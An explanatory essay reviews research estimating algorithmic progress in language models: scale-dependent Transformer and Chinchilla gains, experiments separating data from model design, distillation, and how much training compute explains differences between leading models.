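*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) provides a widely used estimate of past gains from algorithms. It estimated that the training compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so software became nearly three times as efficient each year. At that rate, the methods of 2023 would be about 22,000 times as compute-efficient as those of 2014.

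Researchers who later looked for the individual inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain could at first explain a gain of less than 100-fold. Much of the rest seems to come from two older changes that became more valuable as training runs grew.

### How Ho and colleagues arrived at the figure

Ho also led the 2025 work that combined benchmarks, but the 2024 paper uses a simpler measure, a model's loss when predicting the next word in standard collections of text. The loss is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the word that actually comes next. The paper covers 231 language models with published results. Researchers have reported loss on the same texts for many years, so it allows comparisons between models too far apart in ability for most benchmarks.

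The authors started from a scaling law, an equation that relates loss to the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), D is the amount of training text, and E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. A, B, α and β are constants. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D.

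To account for algorithmic progress, Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the calendar year. The equation then treats a model from 2020 as if it had more parameters and more text than a model of the same size from 2015. They fitted the growth rates to the 231 results. They tried about 90 versions of the equation, and their preferred version gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

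The equation includes a variable for the date but none for any particular algorithm. "Algorithmic progress" is the improvement over time that growth in model size and the amount of training text doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate technical progress. They take the growth in output that growth in labour and capital doesn't explain, called the Solow residual, and attribute it to technology. Such a remainder includes the effects of everything the equation leaves out. Ho and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that theirs may partly reflect better training text.

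Even so, they gave compute more credit than algorithms. Physical training compute had grown about a millionfold since 2014. Multiplied by the 22,000-fold software gain, that gives a 22-billion-fold total gain, and compute accounts for 58% of it on a logarithmic scale. They also calculated Shapley values from the predicted performance of pairs of models, which gave compute 60% to 95% of the credit for the improvement. For example, algorithms get 41% of the credit for the improvement from a 2012 network to a 2016 one, but only 7% for the improvement from an early Transformer in 2018 to GPT-3.

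The 22,000 figure is much less certain than it looks because small differences in the halving time compound over nine years. A halving time of 14 months gives a gain of about 200, while one of 5 months gives about 3 million. Ho and colleagues also noted that they never saw a gain of even 10,000 between two models in their data. They called the extrapolation naive and warned that some innovations might help only at large scale.

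### The search for the missing inventions

If algorithms have improved this much, it should be possible to identify which changes were responsible. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to do this experimentally in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with its older equivalent, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss.

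Most components made little difference. A newer version of the function that each artificial neuron applies improved efficiency by a factor of 1.17, and a newer way of representing word order improved it by a factor of 1.44. Moving the step that rescales numbers between layers nearly doubled efficiency, as did using a better procedure for adjusting the parameters. Different schedules for the size of those adjustments changed efficiency by less than 5%.

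Multiplying these gains together overstates their combined effect. When the researchers reversed four of the changes at once, efficiency fell by a factor of 1.33, rather than the 3.43 expected from multiplying their separate effects. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would perform worse than in the Model T because the other parts don't match it. Removing components one at a time therefore exaggerates the importance of each.

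The full comparison was between the modern Transformer and the design it replaced, the LSTM (long short-term memory network). An LSTM reads text one word at a time and keeps a running memory of what came before. A Transformer can compare each word directly with all the earlier ones. At this small scale, the whole change from LSTM to modern Transformer increased efficiency by a factor of 6.28.

Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other research for changes that are hard to test in small models. They used a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of the model's parts for each word, 3 for better training text, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into pieces. Multiplied by the measured 6.28, these give about 60. The estimate of 22,000 is more than 350 times as large.

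### A gain that grows with the training run

The researchers then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes and found that the move to Transformers was a scale-dependent innovation. The Transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The later refinements apparently were not scale-dependent, since a Transformer with modern components kept roughly the same small advantage over one with 2017-style components at every size.

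Gundlach and colleagues identified one other scale-dependent change, the Chinchilla rebalancing. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI had recommended using additional compute mainly to make models larger. In 2022, a team at DeepMind showed with a model called Chinchilla that developers should increase model size and training text in equal proportion. The earlier recommendation wasted little compute in small training runs but more and more in larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues used the two published scaling laws to calculate the gain from rebalancing instead of measuring it.

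Extending both trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their estimate for a leading training run in 2023, gives a 725-fold gain from the original move to Transformers and a 3.7-fold gain from the rebalancing. Everything else contributes a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 6,930, roughly a third of Ho and colleagues' figure. For 2025, at 2 × 10²³ FLOP, the total rises to 21,400, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 91% of it on a logarithmic scale.

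An invented example shows how growing compute can look like a series of new algorithms. Suppose the old design gains 10 points on a test for every tenfold increase in compute, and the new one gains 15. They score the same at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Developers switch to the new design in year 0, never improve it, and multiply their compute by 100 every three years.

| Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Score, old design | Score, new design | Compute the old design would need to match the new one | Compute efficiency gain |
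|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10¹⁸ | 20 | 20 | 10¹⁸ | 1 |
| 3 | 10²⁰ | 40 | 50 | 10²¹ | 10 |
| 6 | 10²² | 60 | 80 | 10²⁴ | 100 |
| 9 | 10²⁴ | 80 | 110 | 10²⁷ | 1,000 |

The two designs form lines that start together and spread apart on a chart of score against the logarithm of compute. The efficiency gain grows tenfold every three years, or about 2.15-fold a year, although nobody has invented anything since year 0. If compute had stayed at 10²⁰ FLOP, the gain would have stayed at tenfold.

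The usual accounting divides the credit on a logarithmic scale. Over the nine years, compute grew a millionfold and measured efficiency a thousandfold, so the algorithm gets a third of the credit, even though adopting the new design without more compute would have achieved nothing.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* takes the idea to an extreme. In the conventional model, capability equals algorithm quality (A) times training compute (T). The alternative is min(A, T) × T, in which better algorithms help only until A reaches T, so with compute fixed, capability cannot exceed T².

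Scale dependence also makes the measured rate of progress depend on which algorithm is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger modern Transformers, all with the same mixture-of-experts design. Compared with LSTMs, their efficiency gain grows by 63% a year. Compared with ordinary Transformers, the gain stays at twofold, so its growth rate is zero. Both calculations are correct, but a developer who already uses Transformers needs the second one to predict the gain from the series.

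Ho and colleagues had considered this possibility. Some of their equations let the effect of scale change over time, and these matched the data about as well as their preferred version, which keeps the effect fixed. So the historical data alone could not show whether algorithms improved steadily or a few of them benefited from growing compute.

### How much depends on the extrapolation

The scaling experiments are better evidence than a remainder because they compare two known designs directly. But according to Epoch AI's newsletter post, the LSTM runs all used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, while the conclusions concern runs of 10²² to 10²³. The estimated gain at that larger scale therefore depends on extrapolating the trend by five or six orders of magnitude.

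A rough calculation shows how sensitive this extrapolation is to measurement error. A straight line on logarithmic scales through the two measured gains, 6.28 and 26, reaches about 5,900 at the 2023 training scale, not far from the paper's own total. If the larger gain had been measured as 20, the line would reach only 1,700, and if it had been 34, the line would reach 21,000. Errors of this size are plausible, since a later version of the paper revises several of the results and raises the gain at the smaller scale from 6.28 to 7.9.

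Ho and colleagues' figure is also uncertain. Their range runs from 200 to 3 million, so many totals other than 6,930 would also fit well within it. The closeness of the two numbers is therefore weak evidence that Gundlach and colleagues have found the right explanation.

The comparison could also be unfair to LSTMs, because researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers and have hardly studied large LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues admit that better LSTM settings might narrow the gap or change how it grows. On the other hand, their models read passages of only 128 tokens, and Ho and colleagues note that Transformers may have a bigger advantage on long texts.

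Gundlach and colleagues' line implies that Transformers had a 91-fold advantage at the training scale of 2017. A study they cite, by Sanderson and colleagues, estimated the advantage at 20- to 50-fold around 10¹⁹ FLOP. That supports the view that the advantage had grown well beyond 6-fold, though perhaps more slowly than Gundlach and colleagues believe. Ho and colleagues' statistical estimate was only 7.2-fold, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7, but their equation assumed that the Transformer reduced loss by the same proportion at every scale.

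The experiments show clearly that the Transformer's advantage grows over the range tested, which is enough to make a single efficiency number misleading. They don't establish that the advantage keeps growing at the same rate across another million-fold increase in compute, so *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* goes too far in calling the evidence against the conventional model conclusive.

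### Later estimates of the yearly rate

In a 2026 post for Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho collects the estimates made since his 2024 paper. They come from two methods. One, used by Scher (2025), is to choose a level of ability and measure how quickly the compute needed to reach it falls. The other, used by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), is to fit an equation to many models at once.

| Estimate | Yearly software progress | Range |
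|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3× | 2× to 40× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 2× to 50× (95%) |
| Scher, 2025 | 20× | 2× to 200× (80%) |
| Epoch AI's newsletter post, 2026 | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

The figures for Scher and the newsletter post are overall judgements. Scher's calculations alone gave a median of 16. Ho's 2024 paper covers only pretraining and measures loss, while the three 2025 estimates include some of the benefit of later training stages, so a higher number for 2025 doesn't necessarily mean that progress accelerated.

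Measuring progress at one level of ability requires few assumptions, but often leaves only a handful of models to compare. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that is a fivefold gain in a month, or 244-million-fold in a year. The result also depends on the level chosen. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022), whose statistical approach Ho and colleagues later adapted, found that the compute needed to classify 60% of images correctly halved every 7.7 months. For 88%, it halved every 0.67 months, or about 20 days.

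Equations use more of the data but require stronger assumptions. In an Epoch AI newsletter post, Ho reports that the main method in his 2025 paper gave an estimate of sixfold progress a year, while a different statistical method gave twentyfold.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raises a more basic problem. Ho's 2024 equation assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. In reality some are ahead, and the quality of their methods may affect how much compute they use. A developer with a better algorithm might train a larger model because it expects a better return. The largest models would then perform well partly because of their algorithms, and the equation would overestimate compute's contribution. If the developer instead used its better algorithm to save money on a smaller run, the equation would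 underestimate compute's contribution and overestimate software's.

The bias can therefore run in either direction, and it may be large. Ho reports that by Whitfill's reasoning, software progress might be as much as nine times slower than the 2024 estimate, and calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Adding more models of the same kind wouldn't fix the problem, because outsiders still couldn't see which developers had the better methods.

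Ho still thinks a gain of several times a year is likely, because different methods and some direct comparisons support this. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and did far better on a broad test of knowledge. From such comparisons, he infers a gain of 2 to 5 times a year. His best guess of 10 times a year also allows for improvements after pretraining, which the published estimates capture poorly.

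Ho is uneasy about a rate of tenfold a year, which would make DeepSeek-V3's methods about a million times as efficient as those of GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. The two models' designs don't look different enough to explain that. Scale dependence could explain part of the gain, but Gundlach and colleagues' total works out to only 2.23-fold a year. Ho also notes that models had recently improved without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent algorithms can't explain. He suspects that better data accounts for much of the difference.

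### What remains after the Transformer

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from the same experiments. He estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or around 30% a year. He thinks the eight-month halving time mostly results from the method, which counts the Transformer's growing advantage as if it came from new inventions.

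One reader objected that Ho's data include many models from after 2018, with different dates and amounts of compute, so the equation should have shown no progress if later models were no better than earlier ones for the same compute. This is right in principle, but in practice the largest models were usually also the newest, a correlation that Ho and colleagues list as a limitation.

Byrnes also doubts a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that better methods yield about a fourfold gain each year, because he suspects double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, and problems connecting them mean it achieves only 40% of their theoretical speed, down from 60%. Its engineers then restore the 60%. They could call this a 1.5-fold software gain, but someone who measures the company's growth in chips has already counted it. Figures from another reader fit this account.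 Large training runs achieved 30% of their chips' theoretical speed in 2019 and between 38% and 55% in 2024, so the engineering mainly kept efficiency from falling.

As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small training program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It can train a model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, while training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving could come from cheaper hardware (6×), better learning algorithms (5×), engineering for particular hardware (2.5×) and better data (8×). He chose these numbers to fit the total, so they show only that his view is consistent with the result. In this breakdown, learning algorithms improve by a modest 26% a year, even though the cost falls 600-fold over seven years.

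Byrnes's estimate of the core algorithm's contribution may be too low. Another reader listed innovations in DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models that Gundlach and colleagues did not test, including a newer procedure for adjusting parameters that may be worth a factor of 2 alone. A co-author replied that the study covers only 2012 to the first half of 2023 because it was meant to explain Ho's estimate for those years. It therefore can't show that progress since then has been slow. After such comments, Byrnes raised his estimate from 3–5 times to 10 times, though he says he is far from an expert on the subject.

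Some of the remaining small gains may also depend on scale. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, questions the factor of 2 that Gundlach and colleagues allow for mixture-of-experts designs. It cites one study that found a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. Their estimates differ widely, but both studies found that the gain grows with compute.

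### If compute had stopped growing

Forethought estimates from Gundlach and colleagues' results that algorithms would have improved efficiency by far less than 22,000-fold if compute had stayed fixed. With compute growing as it did, efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, doubling about every 7 months. At a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, the same inventions would have produced a 155-fold gain, doubling about every 13 months, and most of that gain would have come from the Transformer alone. The fixed-compute figure is rough, since Gundlach and colleagues mention only a 20-fold gain at that scale in their discussion.

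Past progress at fixed compute was therefore probably much slower than usually estimated. Future progress may not be slow, however, because larger training runs may make new kinds of improvement possible. Someone who stopped scaling at a much higher level of compute might find many improvements that nobody could have used before. Forethought concludes that scale dependence could make rapid progress by AI researchers working with fixed compute either more or less likely.

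The consequences for regulation are clearer. Some people propose capping the size of training runs but worry that better algorithms would soon let developers reach dangerous capabilities below the cap. One proposal would set the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP. It assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, and gives this as a reason to restrict algorithm research too. If most of that fall depends on larger runs, a cap would stay effective for longer and the case for restricting algorithm research would be weaker.

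A government that let compute grow while trying to hold back algorithms would have the opposite problem. A new design might beat a well-tuned older one by so little at small scale that researchers overlook it, but the difference would be hard to miss at large scale. Forethought gives the example of a world that had never discovered the Transformer. By 2026, even a badly built Transformer might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM.

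## An experiment that separated better data from better model design

In August 2025 Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of Zyphra, which develops open models, argued that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is really progress in data. He said companies had moved from barely sorted web text to text that they filter heavily, partly write with other models, and choose to suit the tasks they want their models to do well. Ho calls this the best argument he knows for data's importance in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the newsletter post in which he collected estimates of software progress.

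Part of Millidge's case rests on evidence that others can check, but that evidence doesn't isolate the effect of data quality. Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has almost the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 and performs far better, but it was also trained on more text. Microsoft's small Phi models, trained largely on synthetic (model-written) text, do well for their size. Surge AI, which sells training data produced by experts, had revenue of more than $1 billion, but this shows what companies will pay for data, not how much compute the data saves.

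The rest of Millidge's argument draws on his professional experience training models. He recalls few purely algorithmic changes in recent years that made a large difference. He is also confident that a model of GPT-4's size would have been much worse with GPT-3's training data, though probably nobody has trained one. To test whether data or design matters more, he suggested training an old and a new design on both old and new data with equal compute, and said he would bet on the data.

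Comparing released models is a poor substitute for this test. One such comparison appears in a LessWrong discussion titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*. *Gopher*, a 2021 model from DeepMind, outperformed the open Pythia and Cerebras models of 2023. One participant thought this was slight evidence that better data was responsible, since the older model could hardly have used later algorithms. But DeepMind might have had better unpublished methods, or the later developers might have made mistakes.

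### Six years of recipes and datasets

A year after Millidge suggested the experiment, Patel and Han (2026) reported a small version of it in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. (This is the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, not the Patel who wrote about RL with Kourabi.) Patel and Han trained models on combinations of public model recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP.

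A recipe includes the model's design, the procedure for adjusting its parameters, and settings such as the size of the adjustments. The first recipe is GPT-2's, and the last is from OLMo 2, a fully open model. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, contains about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, is drawn from much larger scrapes of the internet and contains the pages that a trained classifier predicts will improve a model.

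Patel and Han scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. They decided against measuring loss on a fixed text because they were varying the training data, and a model has an advantage when the test text resembles its training data.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data raised compute efficiency by a factor of 12.0 (1.51 a year), and six years of better recipes raised it by a factor of 3.7 (1.24 a year). The yearly gain from recipes is close to the 30% that Byrnes estimated for learning algorithms in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. The 12.0-fold gain from data is well above the total factor of 3 that Gundlach and colleagues allowed for better training text, though their accounting concerned loss, which may respond less to better data than benchmark scores do.

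### Why the two gains do not multiply

If data and recipes improved efficiency independently, using both should produce a gain of 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44-fold. But Patel and Han measured a joint gain of only 1.57-fold a year, which compounds to about 15-fold over six years.

| Compute efficiency gain over 2019 | 2019 data | 2025 data |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 recipe | 1 | 12.0 |
| 2025 recipe | 3.7 | about 15 |

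If both separate gains are measured from the 2019 combination, the newer recipe gives a gain of 3.7 times with old data but only 1.25 times with new data (15 / 12). At least at this scale, someone who already used the best data would have gained little from six years of public work on recipes.

Yet Patel and Han conclude that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent. They fitted a linear model in which each dataset and each recipe adds a fixed number of points to the benchmark score, and it explained 88% of the variance in scores. But a linear model can fit well even when the improvements overlap heavily. The same kind of model, fitted to the logarithms of the four gains in the table, explains 94% of their variance, although the joint gain is only a third of the product. The effect of data is so large that it accounts for most of the variance, and the overlap accounts for little.

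Two improvements that are independent in points may also not be independent in compute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the 2019 combination gains 2 points from its first tenfold increase in compute and 4 points from the next, because small models start out close to guessing. Better data adds 2 points, equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute, and a better recipe adds 1 point, equivalent to a 3.2-fold increase. Together they add 3 points, so they don't interact in the scores. But the third point falls on the steeper part of the curve, where it is equivalent to only a 1.8-fold increase in compute. The joint gain is therefore 18-fold, rather than the 32-fold gain expected from multiplying the two separate gains.

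Chance may also explain some of the gap. The full grid has only one training run for each combination, although Patel and Han repeated some runs with different random starting points. Their error bars cover one standard deviation, so the true value should fall outside them about a third of the time. Still, the joint gain would have to be 1.88-fold a year rather than 1.57-fold to reach 44.

The headline claim that data contributed 3.24 times as much as model improvements comes from dividing 12.0 by 3.7. On the logarithmic scale that researchers normally use to divide credit, data's separate gain is 1.9 times that of model improvements. Because the two gains overlap, data's share of the joint gain is 92% if we count it first and 52% if we count it second. The Shapley value, which averages the two, is 72%. Data comes out ahead in each calculation, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any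 particular ratio.

The total is also surprisingly small. The common estimate of threefold software progress a year would imply about a 730-fold gain over six years, but Patel and Han found a 15-fold gain. Their comparison starts after the invention of the Transformer and leaves out synthetic data and everything after pretraining, so their total should fall somewhat short. Some improvements also matter only in larger training runs.

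### Benchmarks that may favour data

One reader of the post objected to the choice of benchmarks, which could exaggerate the contribution of data. Developers of recent datasets select text that improves test results. If they measured improvement with questions similar to those in OLMES, some of the 12-fold gain would be better preparation for that kind of test. Millidge made a related point about the whole field, comparing newer models to a pupil drilled for an exam, who will beat an equally able pupil who has never seen similar questions.

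Loss on unseen text avoids multiple-choice questions, and OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* recommends it for comparing companies' models, partly because benchmarks quickly become too easy. But this measure has its own bias, because a developer can lower the loss by training on text similar to the test text. Repeating the experiment with several unrelated test texts and harder benchmarks would show how much the result depends on the measure. No such replication seems to have appeared yet.

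In another respect, the experiment may understate the importance of data. At the common ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP needs only about 6 billion tokens, and even OpenWebText has 9 billion. At that ratio, the experiment compares the datasets' quality but not their size. A frontier developer restricted to OpenWebText would run out of text almost immediately.

### What model design does for larger runs

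Patel and Han warn against concluding that model research was much less important than data work. They argue that model research probably helped mainly by making larger training runs possible, rather than by saving compute in runs of a given size. As models and computer clusters grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory or become too slow to be practical.

Millidge develops this idea in *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026). One of his examples is QK norm, which rescales the numbers that determine how much weight a Transformer gives each earlier word. In large models these numbers can grow until training breaks down. Rescaling them has little effect on a small model's loss but is vital for training large models stably. Mixture-of-experts designs remove a different constraint by using only some of a model's parameters for each token. According to Millidge,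 the largest of these models have around 10 trillion parameters, while the largest models that use every parameter for every token have hundreds of billions.

An experiment limited to 10¹⁹ FLOP would show almost no benefit from QK norm. It would also leave out the benefit of FlashAttention, a program that lets chips carry out the Transformer's central calculation faster, because Patel and Han compared models by number of operations, not by running time. So the factor of 3.7 is a reasonable estimate of what better recipes save in a small run, but we can infer little from it about how far companies could have scaled up with the recipes of 2019.

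### Whether better data still helps large models

Patel and Han also suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models. Bad text uses up a small model's limited capacity, but a large model can learn from almost any text. Strict filters also leave less text, so a large model has to train on the same text many times.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested data filtering on a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They applied five filters that kept between 2% and 50% of the text, then trained models of various sizes on the unfiltered sample and each filtered version for as long as more training helped. The smallest models did better with filtered text. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better with the unfiltered sample than with any of the filtered versions. Some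 models also benefited from extra documents with their words in random order, probably because these still show which words occur together.

However, unfiltered text gave better results than filtered text only when the researchers used a lot of compute relative to the amount of text. They estimate that training on a full collection of 240 trillion tokens without filtering might be best at about 10³⁰ FLOP. That is 100 billion times the compute of the largest run in Patel and Han's experiment and far more than any known training run has used. Current frontier developers may want looser filters than small developers do, but this result gives them no reason to abandon filtering.

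Filtering worked better in German, where less text is available. Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026), in *Repetition over Diversity*, started with 500 million web documents and found that training repeatedly on the best ones worked better than training once on a larger, less filtered set. The advantage remained after seven repetitions. Both findings can be right, because Mohri and colleagues trained models repeatedly on the unfiltered text as well, and looked for the best possible result regardless of how much compute it took.

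Better training methods can also make up for a shortage of data. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) assumed a fixed 200 million tokens and unlimited compute. They repeated the text, limited memorisation, used larger models and combined the predictions of several. They estimated that this approach could match a standard method's best result while using 5.17 times less data. Patel and Han would call this a better recipe, but it has the same benefit as having more data. The value of an extra dataset therefore depends on how well developers use the data they already have.

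### Distillation and synthetic data

Patel and Han did not study synthetic data, although AI companies use it widely. Epoch AI considers synthetic data and distillation the strongest part of Millidge's case. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of the performance of Google's BERT with 40% fewer parameters. Training it took 3% of the compute used to train BERT.

This apparent 33-fold efficiency gain excludes the compute used to train the teacher. If training BERT took 100 units of compute, training DistilBERT took 3 more, so the first small model required 103 units. Ten such students would require 130 units in total, or 13 each. Distillation saves compute when many models share a teacher, or when the developer needed the teacher anyway. Estimates of software progress usually include only the student's compute, so the whole 33-fold reduction is counted as better software.

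Developers make synthetic data by having models rewrite web pages into clearer text, as well as by copying a stronger model's answers. *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training*, a post on the AI platform Hugging Face, cites the BeyondWeb project, which reported 7.7 times faster training from systematic rewriting. It also credits quality filtering with an eightfold reduction in the tokens needed for training with another dataset, FineWeb-Edu. The post argues for devoting more compute to data, and gains from different projects may overlap as much as Patel and Han's did, so multiplying the two figures would be unwise.

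Distillation may also explain why models of a given ability get cheaper to run. Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, accepts an estimate that algorithms cut this cost about threefold a year, after allowing for competition and cheaper hardware, and attributes most of that reduction to distillation. The saving is in inference compute, so it can't be added to the gains in training efficiency.

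In *The sample efficiency black hole*, published a few months before the experiment, Patel used distillation to argue that data is the real driver of progress. Open models were only about four months behind the best closed ones. Competitors can collect a model's answers through its public interface, but not its developer's training tricks. He reasoned that catching up would be harder if the tricks mattered more. This argument is suggestive at best, because developers can also learn methods from published papers and from researchers who change jobs.

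Distillation matters less at the frontier, although a company can train a very large model and use it to train the one it sells. Epoch AI thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5. But some studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find very fast software progress, so Ho doubts that better data fully accounts for the estimates.

### How much of recent progress was pretraining

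Patel and Han's result also covers only pretraining, so it leaves out RL, whose environments are themselves a form of data. This omission seems serious given the losses OpenAI published for 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on unseen text from its own codebase. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a commentary on the release, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. It concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after pretraining. If so, even a full explanation of pretraining gains would account for little of what changed in OpenAI's models during those years.

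Pretraining has become more important again since then. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. The change may be partly an artefact, because the test set is small and OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. We also can't tell from the loss alone whether better data, better design or more compute caused the faster decline.

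If data remains the main source of pretraining gains, progress could slow once developers have used the best available text. Patel and Han consider this possible if synthetic data has limited value, but they have no particular reason to expect it. They also cite Greenblatt's observation that AI researchers could test many dataset improvements automatically by training models on different versions and comparing them. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) likewise argues that the need for data would slow an acceleration driven by AI research but not stop it.

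## The finding that computing power explains most differences between leading models

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, whose training compute varied enormously. They concluded that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance differences at the frontier. Away from the frontier, companies' own techniques and progress shared across the field mattered more. Patel and Han, by contrast, compared recipes and datasets at equal compute, so their ratio of data to design doesn't measure how much compute contributes.

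The 80% to 90% figure comes from just two models, and the compute estimate for one of them is probably far too high. The study also leaves out reasoning models, which produced much of the progress after September 2024.

### How the study divides the credit

The researchers used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, after correcting for lucky guesses. They then fitted a regression, an equation that predicts each model's score as closely as possible:

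log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + company effect + remainder

The log-odds of a score *y* are ln(y / (1 − y)). Using them accounts for gains getting harder near 100%. Ten times as much compute raises a score of 50% to 69%, but a score of 80% only to 90%.

The period and company effects are fixed effects, meaning that the equation adds the same amount for every model in a group. Microsoft's company effect is how much better its models do, on average, than models from small developers with the same compute and release period. It captures any lasting advantage, such as better data or more skilled engineers, without anyone measuring it directly. But if a company's methods improve faster than its rivals', that improvement is counted in the remainder.

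Dividing an effect by 0.79 gives the equivalent increase in compute, in powers of ten. Models from the last of the study's three periods had an advantage of 0.69 over those from the first, equivalent to 10^(0.69/0.79), or 7.5 times as much compute. All of that gain appears between the first and second periods, so it is a poor guide to a yearly rate. Microsoft's advantage over small developers was equivalent to 60.5 times as much compute, and DeepSeek's to 2.3 times. The margins of error for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI's advantages include zero.

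Mertens and colleagues then used the Shapley value to divide the variation in scores among compute, period and company, according to how much each improved the equation's predictions. Compute explained 32% of the variation among all 809 models and 45% among the 122 from major developers. Company effects explained 14% to 18%. The three factors left 47% of the variation in the full set unexplained, and this remainder covers everything particular to a single model.

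### Where the 80% to 90% comes from

The headline figure comes from a separate calculation for the best-scoring models of the first and last periods, Meta's Llama 2 70B (which scored 30.2%) and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (which scored 84.6%). The researchers added up the terms of the equation for each model and found that compute made up 77% of the total for Llama 2 and 88% for GPT-4.5.

These shares depend on what amount of compute counts as zero. The published coefficients reproduce both figures if that amount is about 10¹⁸ FLOP. With 10²² FLOP instead, the shares would be 52% and 81%.

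The change between the two models doesn't have this problem. The log-odds rose by 2.5. Compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the difference between the companies 0.3. The remainder subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 was less efficient by OpenAI's standards than Llama 2 was by Meta's. By this calculation, the increase in compute accounts for more than the whole improvement at the frontier.

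That is a claim about improvement over time, which the 32% and 45% don't measure. How much of the variation a factor explains depends on how much it differs between the models in the sample. Models at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th, so compute could account for large differences between them. It would have explained none of the variation if every model had used the same amount, even though no model could exist without it. Shared progress would likewise have explained none if every model had come out in the same month, however fast methods were improving.

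The two kinds of result also support different forecasts. Differences between models are relevant to who will lead, and Mertens and colleagues reasonably conclude that a company or country without a lot of compute will struggle to stay at the frontier. They also warn that frontier progress may slow significantly if compute stops growing as fast. Judging that warning requires knowing how much compute contributes over time and how developers would respond to having less of it. The selection problem that Whitfill raised also applies, because developers with better methods may choose to train larger or smaller models.

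### What an error in the compute estimates would do

The study calculates training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Companies with closed models rarely publish either number, so for 16 large models the researchers used estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai. They acknowledge that these estimates are very uncertain. The study lists GPT-4.5 at 10^27.6 FLOP, or about 4 × 10²⁷.

That is hard to reconcile with the hardware. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision normally used for training. Even 100,000 of them running at full speed for 165 days would perform only 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and training runs rarely achieve much more than half of that speed.

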